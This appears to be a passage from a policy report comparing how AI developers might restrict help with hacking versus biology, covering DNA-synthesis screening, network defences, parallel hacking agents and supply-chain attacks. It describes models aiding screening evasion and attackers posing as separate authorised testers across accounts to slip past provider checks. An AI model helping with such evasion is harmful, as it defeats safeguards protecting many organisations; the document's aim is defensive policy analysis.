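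Experts sometimes overlook how cyber and biological misuse differ in frequency. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes a description of AI-enabled hacking and bioengineering as low-probability, high-impact risks. "Low-probability" fits biology better, because damaging hacks happen every year.

### What can stop a biological attack after the model has helped

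Supporters of strict limits can accept all of this and still argue that hacking needs tighter model safeguards, because a biological attack faces other obstacles. As SecureBio points out, a model can act directly on computer systems, while a biological attacker still has to acquire materials, find equipment and do laboratory work that may fail.

DNA-synthesis screening is one such checkpoint. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with known dangerous ones and check who is buying. The White House issued a new screening policy on November 5, 2026, which the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative describes in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides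 (the units that make up DNA), verify their customers and keep records for eight years or more. Laboratory machines that print DNA must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised.

This checkpoint still has gaps, because the policy does not take full effect until October 2027 and leaves out laboratories and companies without federal money. Two bills in Congress could close that gap. In June, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), from the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, sets a goal of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers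 by 2030.

AI may weaken the later checkpoints too. SecureBio says models are improving at laboratory troubleshooting and at evading screening. The Frontier Model Forum says agents could make biological work easier by using cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. But the Forum also cites tests in which upgraded screening caught some dangerous sequences that AI had reworked.

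Even imperfect checkpoints reduce how much a model's safeguards have to achieve. If safeguards stop 90% of biological attackers and later checkpoints stop 80% of the rest, 2% get through. If hacking agents faced the same safeguards but no later checkpoints, 10% of attackers would get through, and the safeguards would have to stop 98% to match biology. Taken alone, this argument supports stricter safeguards for hacking than for biology, provided that each successful attack does equal harm.

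### Whether networks have checkpoints of their own

Networks do have checkpoints. Access controls limit who can log in and what they can reach, monitoring warns staff of odd behaviour, and segmentation divides a network so that breaking into one part does not expose the rest. The agents that imitated state hacking groups did far worse on the more strictly segmented network, although segmentation may not explain the whole gap. But GPT-6.2 Astra compromised even a hardened network every time in AISI's tests, where nobody was responding to the attack.

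Good defences protect the organisation that has them, but attackers can look for one without them. If every organisation stops 95% of intrusions, an attacker has a 5% chance against any one of them. An agent that tries 200 will break into 10 on average, and almost certainly at least one. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that even a low success rate is profitable when attackers can make attempts on a massive scale.

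A biological attacker could also look for a careless supplier, but a failed attempt is riskier than a failed hack. Under the new US policy, screening systems will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. Monrad and colleagues also want policies and disclosures to keep buyers uncertain about which suppliers might let an order through. By contrast, a failed hack rarely leads to a police investigation, and attackers can often see from outside which organisations run outdated software.

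Staff can also be a checkpoint. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that human operators currently stand between a hacked system and its physical effects, and help with recovery. Organisations that replace those operators with AI may lose both protections.

So networks have real checkpoints, but they are uneven and don't discourage repeated attempts. This supports stricter safeguards on hosted models. However, those safeguards do nothing against an open-weight model on a private machine, while network defences and DNA screening work whichever model the attacker uses. Limits on hacking help can also weaken network defences, because defenders use the same models to find their own weaknesses. By contrast, blocking most people's questions about dangerous viruses does not make DNA suppliers worse at screening.

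### Many small attacks or one large one

The comparison with biology depends heavily on whether to worry more about many small cyberattacks that add up or about one very large attack. Members of the Frontier Model Forum left that question open. The main fear in biology is a single catastrophe.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) distinguishes harms that simply add up from the collapse of a whole social function. A thousand companies that each lose a week's work in different months suffer a large total loss, but their customers can go elsewhere. If all thousand stop in the same week, their customers may have no other supplier.

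Parallel agents make cumulative harm more likely. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separately estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm each success does. Agents can raise the first three without changing the harm per success. For example, an operator who breaks into 10 organisations a month and does $500,000 of damage to each does $60 million of damage a year. Even if no single attack made the news, a thousand such operators would do $60 billion of damage a year, about six times as much as NotPetya.

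Losses like these build up over months, so developers can watch them and tighten their rules. People are harmed while developers wait, but waiting also produces evidence about which restrictions would help. Acting on suggestive evidence made sense in biology because the first clear proof of danger might have been a pandemic. The same reasoning applies to hacking only if one attack could do enormous damage before anyone could respond.

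The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) estimates in *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* that a blackout would have to affect about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a power grid has caused. GovAI found no single technical obstacle to an attack on that scale. The main limit seemed to be the capacity to coordinate attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, which parallel agents might provide.

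GovAI still concluded that this scenario was a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed specifically for it. It reasoned that a model that could help less skilled people do this would probably pose worse dangers in other fields, and that the threat of retaliation deters the most capable states outside active conflict. It thought attacks causing $10 billion in damage would be much easier to carry out and might be a more useful threshold.

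Being able to run many intrusions at once also doesn't mean an attacker can make them succeed together. In the earlier example of 100 companies, each with a 20% chance of being breached, an attacker who wants to disable at least 50 on the same day has less than one chance in a billion if the attempts are independent. But if all 100 rely on one software supplier, a 20% chance of taking over that supplier and disabling its customers through it is a 20% chance of disabling all 100.

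### How one supplier can spread the damage

NotPetya spread from a shared supplier. The attackers hid destructive code in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program used by many companies that did business in Ukraine. The code then spread through their networks to offices around the world. Maersk, which handles about a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, came to a halt for a week, according to BlueDot.

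Maersk recovered partly through luck. A power cut had taken its office in Ghana offline, which saved one copy of a directory the company needed to rebuild its network. Backups are a weaker reason to treat cyber misuse more leniently than biological misuse when an attack can also reach the backups.

None of this required agents, but agents that run intrusions in parallel could make a similar event more likely. If one organisation in 100 supplies software that thousands of others depend on, an operator who breaks into four organisations at random has a 4% chance of entering at least one such supplier, and an operator who breaks into 200 has an 87% chance. An operator inside a supplier could then attack the organisations that depend on its software, turning separate break-ins into one large event.

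An attacker who breaks into a supplier still has to gain control of something that reaches its customers, such as software updates, and has to want to cause disruption. The ShinyHunters affiliate who reached about 200 companies through one supplier wanted their data, and thieves usually have little reason to shut their victims down. The greater danger comes from states, people who want destruction for its own sake, and mistakes. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* warns that a higher volume of attacks could make accidental catastrophes more likely.

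Shared suppliers can cause similar damage without an attacker. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that caused more than $5 billion in damage. Suppliers can reduce this risk by sending each update to a few customers first and watching for problems.

AI itself may create new shared suppliers. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that a model shared by many financial agents becomes a more valuable target as more firms depend on it. It also points out that agents help defenders with monitoring and response.

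Parallel agents therefore increase cumulative harm most directly, and they raise the chance of a very large event when many organisations share a weak point. The second effect is the better reason to borrow rules for biological misuse, though an event the size of NotPetya would be far smaller than a severe pandemic.

### Three requests

The reasons for leniency apply much more to some hacking requests than to others. The table covers three requests to a capable hosted model, with the four-part test from earlier used to assess the original three reasons.

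| Reason for leniency | Explain a known flaw | Test one authorised system | Run an agent against 200 organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tools are public | Holds: the explanation is public, and someone still has to apply it | Partly holds: scanners are free, but the agent adapts them to the target | Fails while hosted agents are well ahead of free ones |
| Attacks need skilled people | Mostly holds: the reader still has to do the work | Weak: the agent can do most of the technical work | Mostly fails: one fairly skilled person can replace a team |
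| Investigators can trace attacks | Adds little: no attack has happened | Holds if the provider has verified the tester | Weak against a careful operator |
| Defenders need the same help | Holds | Holds | Weak: few defenders have permission from 200 organisations |
| Owners can patch and restore | Holds if a fix exists | Holds: the owner can prepare | Weak: many owners have no warning |
| Damage stays contained | Holds | Holds unless the system serves many others | Doubtful: one victim may be a shared supplier |

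AI models should usually be allowed to explain known flaws. System administrators need to know what a flaw does and how urgently to fix it, and much of this information is already in public advisories. In RAND's trial, even novices who could question a chatbot for hours almost never completed the harder attacks. A request for a working exploit for a flaw patched last week is different, because the model would do the difficult part while many systems remained exposed.

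When someone asks for help testing one system, the main question is whether its owner has agreed, and the wording of the request cannot establish that. The Frontier Model Forum says effective screening often has to consider who is asking, what kind of target is involved, and whether the help would remove a major obstacle to an attack. Verified access works well for established security companies, but the forum warns that smaller organisations may lack the staff to meet strict vetting requirements.

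Providers could offer those organisations a simpler check. The provider would give the user a code to place on the system, much as website owners do to obtain a security certificate. This would show that the user controls the system, although an intruder who had already taken it over could also pass. Providers would still need to limit the agent to that system and apply stricter checks if the system distributes software to others.

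Running a hacking agent against 200 organisations deserves restrictions close to those on high-risk biology. Some security companies have hundreds of clients, and a provider could approve each company after seeing its clients' consent. Public agencies scan the internet to warn owners about exposed systems, but they can usually give useful warnings without breaking in, so they don't need an agent that does. If an approved operator went beyond the agreed targets, the provider could cut off the agent midway, though a fast campaign might already have done damage.

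An attacker targeting 200 organisations would present each one as a separate authorised test, perhaps from a different account. Providers therefore need to count how many unrelated organisations a user's agents target, and to look for the same methods and infrastructure across accounts.

### Whether "cyber" is too broad a category

One rule for all cyber requests would either block the explanation of a known flaw or allow the campaign against 200 organisations. A single rule for biology would likewise treat a student's question about how viruses enter cells like a request to make a virus spread more easily. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that safeguards should concentrate on capabilities associated with large-scale harm, because the same technologies help researchers develop vaccines and medicines.

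Developers should compare particular activities rather than whole fields. The hacking activities that most resemble high-risk biology are unauthorised campaigns against many organisations, attacks on suppliers that could spread to their customers, code that spreads by itself, and sabotage of essential services. Each could let one user do widespread harm before others could respond, and few honest users need help with these activities outside a supervised project. Developers can justify blocking them by default, even before there is proof that they lead to disaster.

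Explaining flaws, reviewing code and testing a single system are more like ordinary laboratory work. Developers can start with fewer restrictions on these activities and tighten them if evidence of harm grows. They should move an activity into the strict group when agents can repeat it against many strangers with little effort, even if each attempt looks no more dangerous than before.
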